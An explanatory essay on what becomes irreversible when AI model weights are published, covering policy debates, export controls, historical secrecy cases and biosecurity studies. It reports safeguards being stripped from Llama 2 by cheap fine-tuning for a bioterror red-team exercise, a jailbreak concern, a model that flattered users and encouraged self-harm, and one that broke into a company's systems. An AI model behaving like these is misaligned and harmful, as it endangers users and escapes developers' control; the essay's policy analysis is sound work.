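# What exactly becomes irreversible when model weights are released

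## What is the dispute over controlling materials instead of models?

Some AI developers keep their models on their own computers and sell access, which they can shut off at any time. Others let anyone download their models and cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. For this reason, many researchers and companies describe publishing a model as irreversible.

Many people worry that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Supporters of materials-first policy think governments can best prevent this by controlling synthetic DNA, equipment and laboratories, and should not restrict the models. Critics reply that a mistake about release is permanent because nobody can take back a released model, whereas a government can tighten its laboratory rules later. The strength of this argument, called the one-way-bet argument, depends on what exactly becomes irreversible when a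 developer publishes a model.

### Weights, and what it means to release them

A modern AI model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one affects the other. During training, a program runs enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the network and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a file that can be copied for almost nothing.

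Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models or DeepSeek's R1. Users of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, send requests to a service and never hold the weights. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", since most developers who publish weights keep their training data and code private, and some attach a restrictive licence.

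*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists what changes when model weights are released. More people get access, and they can customise the model far more freely. They can also run it on their own machines, which a hospital with confidential records may badly want. The developer can no longer withdraw access and, by default, no longer sees how people use the model.

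Customising a model mostly means fine-tuning it, which is further training on new data at a small fraction of the original cost. For instance, a general model fine-tuned on many radiological images gets better at reading scans. People can also improve a model's performance without changing its weights by building scaffolding, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, documents or several attempts at a task. A very simple example is a calculator that the model can use.

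Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. A developer can build them into the weights by training the model to decline certain requests. It can also put them around the model by filtering questions and answers, keeping logs for staff to search, and suspending accounts. A closed model can have both kinds. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on open models and biological risk, points out that whoever downloads a model gets the weights without the surrounding software, so any safeguard on an open-weight model has to be in the weights themselves. Anyone who has the weights can also keep training them, which is why Bengio and colleagues judge safeguards much easier to remove from open models than from closed ones.

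### The case for materials first

In 2023, much of official Washington was focused on AI models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Senate that within two or three years AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large biological attack. President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, with a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Early in 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball argued in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that Washington was focusing on the wrong layer of the production chain.

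Ball regards software as a form of knowledge, which spreads whether or not a government approves. He thinks limiting the rules to a few frontier companies would not solve this problem, because others catch up so fast. The French company Mistral had just released an open model that matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on standard tests with about a quarter as many weights, 46.7 billion against 175 billion. Legal thresholds based on computing power become outdated for the same reason. If a better design cut the computing needed by a tenth, lawmakers would have to decide whether to lower the threshold by a tenth as well.

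Legitimate businesses would mostly obey the rules, but a fine from the Department of Commerce would not deter someone planning a biological attack. Ball argues that a rule strong enough to stop an attacker would have to reach everybody. The state would have to clear the internet of useful datasets, free tools for building models, and open models already in circulation. It would also have to remove models that met the official standard when they were released, since an attacker could modify them afterwards. Even small models would have to be removed, and Ball mentions one for designing mRNA sequences that would cost about $1,000 to train on rented computers. He concludes that this would require nothing less than a national firewall like China's.

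He does not object to narrower rules, such as minimum standards for AI in medical devices. He draws a comparison with textbooks, where a state can decide which ones its schools use, but a ban on publishing unapproved ones is a very different kind of law.

A weapon, unlike a model, is physical, and making one takes a laboratory, machines that synthesise DNA or RNA, and practical skill that no recipe can convey. Ball thinks governments can regulate such equipment, even strictly, without intruding much on speech or science. He proposes export controls on synthesis machines and mandatory synthesis screening, in which sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA check what customers order and who they are. He also proposes identity checks on the customers of data centres and automated "cloud" laboratories, and diplomacy to get other countries to do the same. He says these measures would not remove all the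 risk. His list also goes beyond materials, since the data-centre checks regulate computing.

Part of his case was that the evidence of danger looked weak. A RAND study published the week before compared teams planning a hypothetical attack with the internet alone against teams that also had a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were. This part of his case is weaker now. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The enforcement argument still holds, because a more dangerous model is no easier to keep from criminals once it is on the internet.

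Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a related view for a different reason. *AI safety is not a model property*, their March 2024 essay, argues that a model often lacks the information needed to identify its user's purpose. A phishing email, for example, can read like any ordinary email, because the harmful part is the web page it links to, which the model isn't given. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor think much the same is true in biology, where most of an attacker's questions would be about synthetic biology in general. To be sure of never helping an attacker, a model would have to refuse everyone in bioengineering.

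They conclude that defences against misuse must sit primarily outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, this means email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. For biology, they think the hard steps are obtaining materials, growing cultures without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. They accept that developers should train models to refuse a few kinds of content that are harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. They also admit that defences outside the model place a heavy burden on the rest of society, which did not choose to build the model.

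In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that they had gone too far. He argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that finding the best place takes case-by-case judgement. He thinks blanket statements that rule out either level are unhelpful. On this view, the disagreement is mostly one of emphasis, and it may not matter much for a closed model, because the developer can work at both levels.

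The dispute matters more when weights are open. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say closed models have a notable advantage, because the company can review an account's past queries to identify malicious use. They consider this far easier than building safety into the model, since an analyst with hundreds of queries from one account has much more evidence than a model given a single request. A developer that has published its weights cannot do this for people who run the model on their own machines. The remaining defences are the safeguards it trained into the weights and those that other people maintain in the physical world.

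### The one-way-bet argument

Suppose, then, that a government follows the materials-first advice and the physical defences turn out to be too weak. What can it do at that point? The one-way-bet argument starts from this question. No single author sets it out in full, and the version here is a reconstruction from several:

1. Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights.
2. Governments and companies can change physical controls later.
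3. If those controls prove too weak, withholding the weights would have prevented serious harm.

Therefore developers should not release the weights until someone has shown that the physical controls suffice.

The name comes from the difference between two possible mistakes. If a developer holds back a model that would have done no harm, the public goes without its benefits for a while, but the developer can still release it later. If the developer releases a model that the physical controls cannot cope with, the government can improve the controls, but the model stays available in the meantime and permanently afterwards. According to the argument, the developer should therefore start by withholding the model, because that is the only choice that can be reversed.

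Support for premise 1 is easy to find. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says a model's risks spread internationally and irreversibly once its weights are public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an essay on how to govern open models, says they come with "no undo button". It also comes closest to the conclusion, because it distinguishes advanced open-weight models from the many less advanced ones and argues that openness for the advanced models should depend on demonstrated safety.

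Premise 2 is close to common sense, and writers who favor controlling materials first also rely on it. A government could adopt, tighten or repeal any measure on Ball's list.

The clearest source for premise 3 is *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a forum post from shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. It considers models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The author guesses that releasing such models with open weights would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which only well-guarded closed models had these abilities. Most of that figure comes from a small added chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. The author stresses that the estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on how many half-competent bioterrorists there are. The post adds that much better synthesis screening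 could remove most of the risk at this level of capability, but that such defences were not in place, and that keeping the weights closed would mostly deal with the problem.

Yet the author does not campaign against release, and advises others who worry chiefly about larger AI risks not to do so either. Open weights help outside researchers study how to keep AI under control and make the public more aware of what AI can do. The author thinks these benefits probably outweigh the expected deaths, because the author puts the chance of AI systems escaping human control altogether at roughly 30%. The author therefore accepts something very like premise 3 without drawing the conclusion.

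### Who grants that a release cannot be undone

Both sides largely accept Premise 1. Narayanan and Kapoor, who want the defences outside the model, also co-wrote the 2024 paper on open foundation models in which Kapoor and colleagues say that "open release of model weights is irreversible". A developer can work with the websites that distribute the weights to stop new downloads, but it cannot revoke the copies that people already have, and those people can share them directly with one another. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that anyone has measured the danger properly. They ask for evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what existing models, the internet and other means already allow.

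Bengio and colleagues, whose report takes no position on policy, also call open-weight releases irreversible. They add that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user at once, while the developer of an open model can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it.

Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies. A group of technology firms responded on 24 July 2026 with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The signatories oppose prohibition, but they acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that the original developer cannot control released weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders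 against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers have, and that relying on a few closed models would leave the country with single points of failure.

Amodei replied on 27 July in a post for Anthropic, which some people had accused of wanting a ban to protect its business. He denied that the company had ever advocated one and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also said that open models may be riskier than closed ones, because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to them and because released weights "cannot be withdrawn". He argued that banning American firms from using open models would not reduce this risk, since legitimate American firms are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. Ball had made almost the same point about criminals two years earlier. But Amodei wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently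 capable models, open and closed, and he says China would have to take part for this to be effective.

Ball also relies on a version of premise 1. He argues that regulating models is futile because software cannot be removed from the internet once it is there. Someone persuaded by the one-way bet concludes from the same fact that the time to act is before the upload.

### Three things that may not come back

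All these authors call the release of model weights irreversible, but they mean slightly different things by it. Kapoor and colleagues mean that nobody can revoke the copies. The signatories of the letter add that nobody can trace modified versions. Both concerns stem from a worry about what strangers will be able to do from now on. It helps to separate three possible meanings.

**Released facts** are statements or data that become known through the release, as they would through publication in a journal. For example, if a friend lets slip how a film ends, you still know the ending even if they apologise.

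**A reusable tool** is the model as a working system, which its holder can question, retrain and connect to other software indefinitely. Similarly, someone who is given a sewing machine can make curtains, tents and things the giver never had in mind for as long as the machine runs.

**The capability floor** is the best AI capability available to anyone with a given budget, whatever developers or governments later decide. Similarly, almost anyone can now take a sharp photograph with a phone for very little money, and this would still be true if one manufacturer stopped selling phones, because a dozen others sell similar ones.

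Losing one of the three doesn't always mean losing the others. If every copy of a released model vanished overnight, its holders would lose the tool but keep what they had learned from it. The floor would drop only to the level of the next-best model that anyone could still get, which might be much lower or no lower at all.

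## What can still be done after weights have been published?

Nobody can delete every copy of a released model overnight. But undoing a release could also mean stopping the file from spreading further, stopping people from running the model, correcting its faults, or cancelling the effects it has already had. How far each of these is possible varies a lot. Most of them are fairly easy with a closed model, so it helps to begin there.

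### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and had taken it offline by Friday evening. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* attributes the shutdown to a private letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, even one living in the United States, could use Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. According to an article in Lawfare, the bureau cited a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards, in this case the ones against cyberattacks. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

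The government then relaxed the order in steps. A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners", according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with additional safeguards, after 18 or 19 days, depending on how the hours are counted. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions.

The order was a clumsy way to withdraw a model. American customers lost access because of a rule about foreigners, and its legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that until then the department had consistently held that using software over the internet, without receiving the technology or source code, did not involve an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the question unsettled.

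But the withdrawal cut off customers' access within hours, and less than three weeks later Anthropic could offer the model again in a safer form. A developer that keeps its weights private can also cut off individual customers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned accounts after finding that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

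The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its model GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets almost anyone use, alter and redistribute it. According to Lawfare's article, Z.ai advertised that any business could run the model on its own hardware, anywhere. A letter to Z.ai three days later could not have had the same effect as the letter to Anthropic.

Some developers go through both situations with the same model. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the full weights by 27 July. During those eleven days, it could still have decided not to publish them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recommends more research on this kind of staged release, because a developer can watch for unexpected uses and revise its plans before it publishes the weights,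 which it cannot undo.

### Deleting copies and stopping their spread

To delete every copy of a published model, someone would first have to find them all, and there is no register of who has one. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Download counts are a poor guide to the number of copies, because an automated system may fetch the same file repeatedly, and people can pass copies to one another without any website recording it. The files are also easy to hide, since even a very large model fits on a pocket-sized drive. A court could order known holders to delete their copies, but a single copy that it missed would be enough to replace all the others.

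Publishers have tried several times to stop further distribution. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent. Everyone who downloads a torrent can also supply the file to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove copies, and later in March the code-sharing site GitHub removed a download script after Meta filed a copyright complaint. By then hobbyists were already running the smaller versions on laptops. In June US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained in a letter to Meta's chief executive that the leak had made the model available to anyone in the world, without monitoring.

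Meta never meant the general public to have those files. In other cases the publisher released a model deliberately and then thought better of it:

- Researchers at Microsoft published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and removed them within about a day, explaining that they had skipped a required test for toxic output. People who had downloaded the model in the meantime uploaded it again.
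- The company Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, in August 2024, nearly two years after the release. Volunteers put up a mirror on Hugging Face, the same site from which Runway had removed it.

Microsoft's researchers acted about as fast as anyone could hope for, but it made little difference because people start downloading a popular model within the first hour.

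Removing a model from a hosting site still has some effect. *Responsibility follows control*, a dri.es essay on who should answer for harm involving open models, points out that a website hosting model files decides what security checks to run on them and what access restrictions to enforce. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that ending service can make a model much less accessible. Removal presumably deters mostly people who were only mildly interested, since someone who wants the model for an attack has a strong reason to keep looking.

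### What it takes to run a large model

Someone who has a copy of the weights may still lack the hardware to use them. To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the weights in fast memory, and large models need far more of that than ordinary computers have.

The arithmetic is simple. Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a billion weights take two gigabytes. Users can shrink the model by rounding each weight to 8 or even 4 bits, at some cost in quality. This gives the following minimum amounts of memory:

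| Number of weights | At 16 bits each | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

An ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can run the smallest of these models at 4 bits with plenty of memory to spare. The model in the 120-billion row is about the size of gpt-oss-120b, which fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

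Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, has about a trillion weights. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least four of them at 4 bits per weight and fifteen at 16 bits, not counting memory for the text it is processing. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), and even at 4 bits it is too large for a standard server with eight H200s.

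These models use only a small share of their weights for each word they produce, about 32 billion out of a trillion in Kimi K2.5. This makes them much faster than their size suggests, but the weights they use change from word to word, so the computer still needs quick access to all of them. A user can keep most of the weights on a disk and read them in as needed, but each answer will then take a long time.

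The hardware needed to run the largest models puts them out of reach for most people, but it is much less of an obstacle to a small group with some money. An attacker needs only enough hardware for one user, not the data centre that a company with a million customers needs. Cloud companies typically rent out chips like the H200 for a few dollars an hour each. At three dollars, running four H200s day and night for a month would cost less than $9,000. An attacker could also buy the hardware. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory for about $10,000, and two of them linked together can hold a trillion weights at 4 bits.

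The hardware barrier also falls over time. The memory needed to run a given model gets cheaper as hardware improves, and newer small models can often do what only large ones once could, as with the Mistral model that matched GPT-3.5. Someone who can't run a published model when it is released may be able to run it a few years later, because the file will still be available.

### Hosts, chips and export controls

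Most people never set up such hardware. They use a hosting service, a company that runs an open model on its own machines and sells access to it, much as a closed developer does. The National Law Review article gives an idea of the scale: in mid-2026 roughly 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models, went to Chinese models. Many of these are free to download, and yet their users pay somebody else to run them. (OpenRouter's figures cannot show how many people run their own copies, which nobody is in a position to count.)

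A company that hosts a published model can do most of the things the original developer gave up by publishing, from filtering requests to dropping the model. A company that only rents out computers can do less, because it knows who is paying but usually not which model the customer is running or what for. Dean Ball's proposed physical controls included identity checks on data centre customers, which would apply to these companies.

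Governments could try to exert control through these companies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

Once weights are published, the file itself is a poor point of control. US export rules do not apply to "published" software and technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. It left out open-weight models because of the exemption for published technology, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. A modified version of an open model came under the rule only if someone had trained it further with at least 2.5 × 10^25 calculations, far more than an ordinary user could afford. The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computing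 power than the most advanced published one, so each stronger open release would have left fewer closed models under control. The entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as defunct.

Hosting services look more promising, since they are companies that regulators can locate. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that US officials were considering whether to make American firms liable for hosting Chinese models, and whether to add Chinese developers to the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Such measures could make the models harder to buy as a service in the United States, but they would be much harder to enforce beyond that. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, to a version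 improved by an American start-up, or to a derivative hosted in Europe.

It also describes a case in which running a model privately helped the defenders. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted AI help with the forensic work. Hosted models blocked the requests, so it ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. A rule that kept attackers from running such models would also have hindered that investigation.

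Restricting chips is the other option, because a model is harmless if nobody has the hardware to run it. The United States already restricts which chips Nvidia may sell to China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers adapt their methods to weaker hardware, enforcement has gaps, and the grey market is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it. It recommends several layers of control, including limits on who may use models through a service. US policy has also been inconsistent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that new licensing reopened a path for H200 sales to China in January 2026, while members of Congress were becoming more interested in restricting remote access to advanced chips.

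Selling more chips abroad may make published weights useful to more people. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* argues that many businesses and governments prefer open models for privacy and customisation, and that most of the best ones are Chinese, so extra chips outside America currently favour Chinese models. But chip controls are poorly suited to preventing misuse in biology. They can slow a country that wants to train a leading model or serve one to millions of people, but they are much less likely to stop a group that needs four chips for a month.

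China could restrict its own models before their weights are published, when its control is strongest. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* describes draft rules, open for comment until 15 November 2026, that would cover models above certain thresholds, such as two trillion weights or a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The restrictions would not apply to access through websites, apps and other hosted services. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion weights, so if the rules take effect as drafted, Moonshot might need permission to publish the weights of a successor. The rules would not affect the copies of K3 that are already abroad.

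### Correcting faults and cancelling effects

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open model gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have recalled in the same way. A service that hosts an open model can install a corrected version for all its customers, so a fix may still reach a large share of ordinary users. It will not reach the people who matter most for biological misuse, because malicious users have an incentive not to adopt safety improvements (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, 2023).

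Undoing a model's effects is a separate problem, and it is almost as hard with a closed model. People used Fable 5 for three days before Anthropic switched it off, and afterwards they still knew what they had learned from it and could still run any code it had written for them. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Deleting every copy of those generators would not remove the images already made.

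When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, the model stopped having new effects, but a published model can keep having them as long as someone has a copy and the hardware to run it. So the permanent part of a release is that copies exist beyond anyone's control. How many people can use those copies, and how easily, still depends partly on the companies that host models, the supply of chips, and the governments that regulate both.

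## Does a release put new facts into the world?

Releasing a model resembles publishing a book or a scientific paper in that anyone with a copy has the information in it. Dean Ball relies on this resemblance when he treats software as a form of knowledge that no government can hold back. But a model, like a publication, adds new facts only if people could not already find them elsewhere.

Training spreads information from the text across a model's weights, because that information helps the model predict what comes next. Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Meta trained it on around two trillion word fragments, which is several thousand gigabytes of text, so the file can contain only a small part of that text word for word. Users get facts out by asking questions, and the answers may be right, slightly wrong or invented.

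### The hydrogen-bomb article

A reader who has understood a paper can still explain its idea to someone else, who can write it down again, even if the journal retracts the paper and libraries take it off the shelves. Governments that want to keep a fact secret therefore have to act before publication, as the United States tried to do in 1979.

The Progressive, a left-wing monthly magazine, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland used public sources to write an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. In February 1979 the managing editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. The department asked the magazine to leave some of them out, the magazine refused, and the government went to court.

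The government wanted only certain technical passages removed. According to affidavits quoted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the basic conceptual secret took up eleven lines of the manuscript, and competent scientists might well have been able to work it out from public documents.

Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, ruled for the government. He accepted that some of the information was scattered across public sources, but found that Morland had put it together more fully and accurately than anything in print had, and that the article contained key concepts he could not find in public sources. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he worried that it could save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from dead ends. He gave an example from the late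 1930s, when French physicists left an elementary step out of their equation for a nuclear chain reaction and no other physicist noticed for about a year.

Warren also relied on what he called the "disparity of risk", which is the one-way-bet argument applied to a magazine article. A later court could correct him if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but nobody could undo a nuclear war if he wrongly allowed publication and it led to one.

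The injunction stopped Morland's article for several months, but it could not stop other people from doing the same research. In a June 1979 recording from Minnesota Public Radio, Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, said that a Milwaukee Sentinel reporter who had had no contact with the magazine spent a week in public libraries and then published his own article on thermonuclear weapons. The court order barred Knoll from saying whether the reporter had got it right. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter about bomb design by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer. Once other newspapers had published the information, the government abandoned the case, and The Progressive printed its article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

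The ban on confirming the reporter's article shows that part of a secret's value is knowing which account is correct. Someone with five conflicting descriptions of a bomb knows much less than someone with one reliable description. A model's answers usually come without that kind of confirmation.

### The bird-flu papers

A dispute over H5N1 bird flu research in 2011 and 2012 ended with two papers being published in full. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few hundred people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to know whether the virus could acquire this ability in nature. They made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier's team sent its paper to Science, and Kawaoka's sent one to Nature.

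In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board feared that somebody might use those details to start a pandemic. The journals held the papers back while officials looked for a way to send the full versions to people with a legitimate need, such as researchers who monitor flu in poultry.

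In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because they saw no practical way to decide quickly who should get the withheld details. In March the board examined revised versions and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. It now thought the papers would not immediately enable misuse and the data could help researchers spot dangerous strains in the wild. The Dutch government still required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his final version to Science. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

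The board could change its mind in March because nobody had yet published the details. Once Fouchier's paper was out, the six members who still objected to it could no longer get the decision reversed. Moonshot AI had a similar chance to reconsider during the eleven days between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights.

In both disputes, though, officials could point to the passages that worried them. A file of 70 billion numbers has no such passages to delete, so a developer that wants to keep information out of a model would do better to start with the training data, before training.

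### Knowledge that people can lose

Morland's article and the flu papers contained knowledge that can be written down, but MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that much of what weapons designers know cannot. Their work challenges the common belief that nobody can uninvent a weapon.

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and pass on in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so people cannot pass it on through documents alone. A bread recipe is explicit, but knowing by touch when the dough is ready is mostly tacit, and people usually learn it by baking with someone who can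 already do it.

Much of the evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its physicists at first expected that producing plutonium or enriched uranium would be hard and that turning it into a bomb would be simple. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

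MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if nuclear weapons design stopped and no new generation learned it from the old one, the world would have uninvented nuclear weapons in an important, though qualified, sense. A country that wanted them again would still have the textbooks but would have to reinvent much of the rest instead of copying it. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge in its account of how to make disarmament as irreversible as possible.

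It is hard to say how much of the difficulty of building a bomb comes from a lack of skill. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in a CIA journal, begins with a long list of other things a country needs, including uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. The Soviet Union had detailed intelligence from Los Alamos by 1945 and did not test a bomb until 1949, but it spent much of that time producing plutonium.

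Facts in a model are explicit knowledge, since people can copy them in a computer file. They will not disappear when a generation of scientists retires, so they are unlikely to be lost through uninvention. But they may also be a smaller part of what it takes to build a weapon than they seem. An attacker with all the relevant scientific literature could still lack the practised skill to use it, and that skill does not come with the weights.

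However, some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has written it down. An expert who answers a beginner's questions puts some of it into words, and a model might be able to do the same. Researchers have tried to measure how much of this knowledge models can provide, using the Virology Capabilities Test, an exam on laboratory troubleshooting, and a laboratory trial published in 2026.

### Llama 2 and the 1918 flu

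In 2023 a hackathon at MIT set off an argument about what a released model adds to public knowledge. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes the event. The researchers recruited 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and gave them one to three hours to find out how feasible it would be to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, which killed 50 to 100 million people. The researchers chose this virus because people today have considerable immunity to it, so an attack with it would probably not spread.

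Participants asked two versions of Llama-2-70B questions side by side, and they could search the web for papers that the models mentioned. The "Base" version had Meta's safeguards. For the "Spicy" version, outside developers had removed the safeguards by fine-tuning the model for about $200, and the researchers had trained it further on virology papers. Participants had to pretend to be bioterrorists and make this obvious in every question. This imitated future models with reliable safeguards, because even Llama 2's imperfect safeguards would usually catch such blatant requests.

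Eleven of the 17 kept closely to these instructions. The Base model refused almost all openly malicious requests, while the Spicy model nearly always tried to answer them. No participant obtained all the information needed, though one came very close. The researchers then questioned the Spicy model themselves and reported that it could supply every missing piece if asked the right question. They estimated that it could guide a user through the easiest route in half an hour, if the user could recognise and ignore its false statements.

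That condition is hard to meet. Someone who can spot the false statements already knows a good deal of the subject, and the participants lost considerable time to invented facts and citations. The results also contain little sign of new facts. Gopal and colleagues say that online resources and scientific publications already contained enough information to map out several feasible routes, and they found that the extra training on virology papers did not noticeably improve the model's accuracy.

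The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn criticised the study in *Propaganda or Science*, an essay on the evidence for restricting open models. The main objection was that no group did the same task with only the internet, so nobody could tell how much the models had helped. The writer also objected that the paper did not explain the basis for a claim added in its second version, that the extra training had made no difference.

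Before anyone restricts open models, 1a3orn wants evidence that a model provides information people could not easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of such information is what stops people from making biological weapons. The main obstacle to making an atomic bomb, 1a3orn writes, is probably access to refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks. Supporters of controlling materials first make much the same argument about synthetic DNA.

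Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They worry that models simplify information, bring it together in one place and make a project look feasible, which affects what people attempt. They do not claim that people could not get the information otherwise. 1a3orn responded by imagining a world in which nobody had invented Google's search method until 2020, and rewriting their passage as a warning about search engines. The parody works quite well, although a search engine cannot plan a project with its user.

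One of the study's authors replied to 1a3orn, accepting that an internet-only group would have made the study much more rigorous and that the results did not show that the open models of the time significantly raised the risk from non-experts. But the author thought 1a3orn had missed that models are useful as cheap experts, which can explain a difficult concept or help a beginner work out whether an experiment has succeeded. Beginners in a university laboratory usually take such questions to a senior graduate student. 1a3orn answered that these questions are innocent in themselves, so anyone can also ask a closed model.

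If a released model matters because it acts as a cheap expert, then releasing it is largely unlike publishing a paper. A virology paper contains the same sentences for every reader and cannot answer a follow-up question. If a model is dangerous because it acts as a patient tutor, the danger comes from the reusable tool, so showing that all its facts were already in the library does not settle whether the release is dangerous.

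### RAND's comparison with the internet

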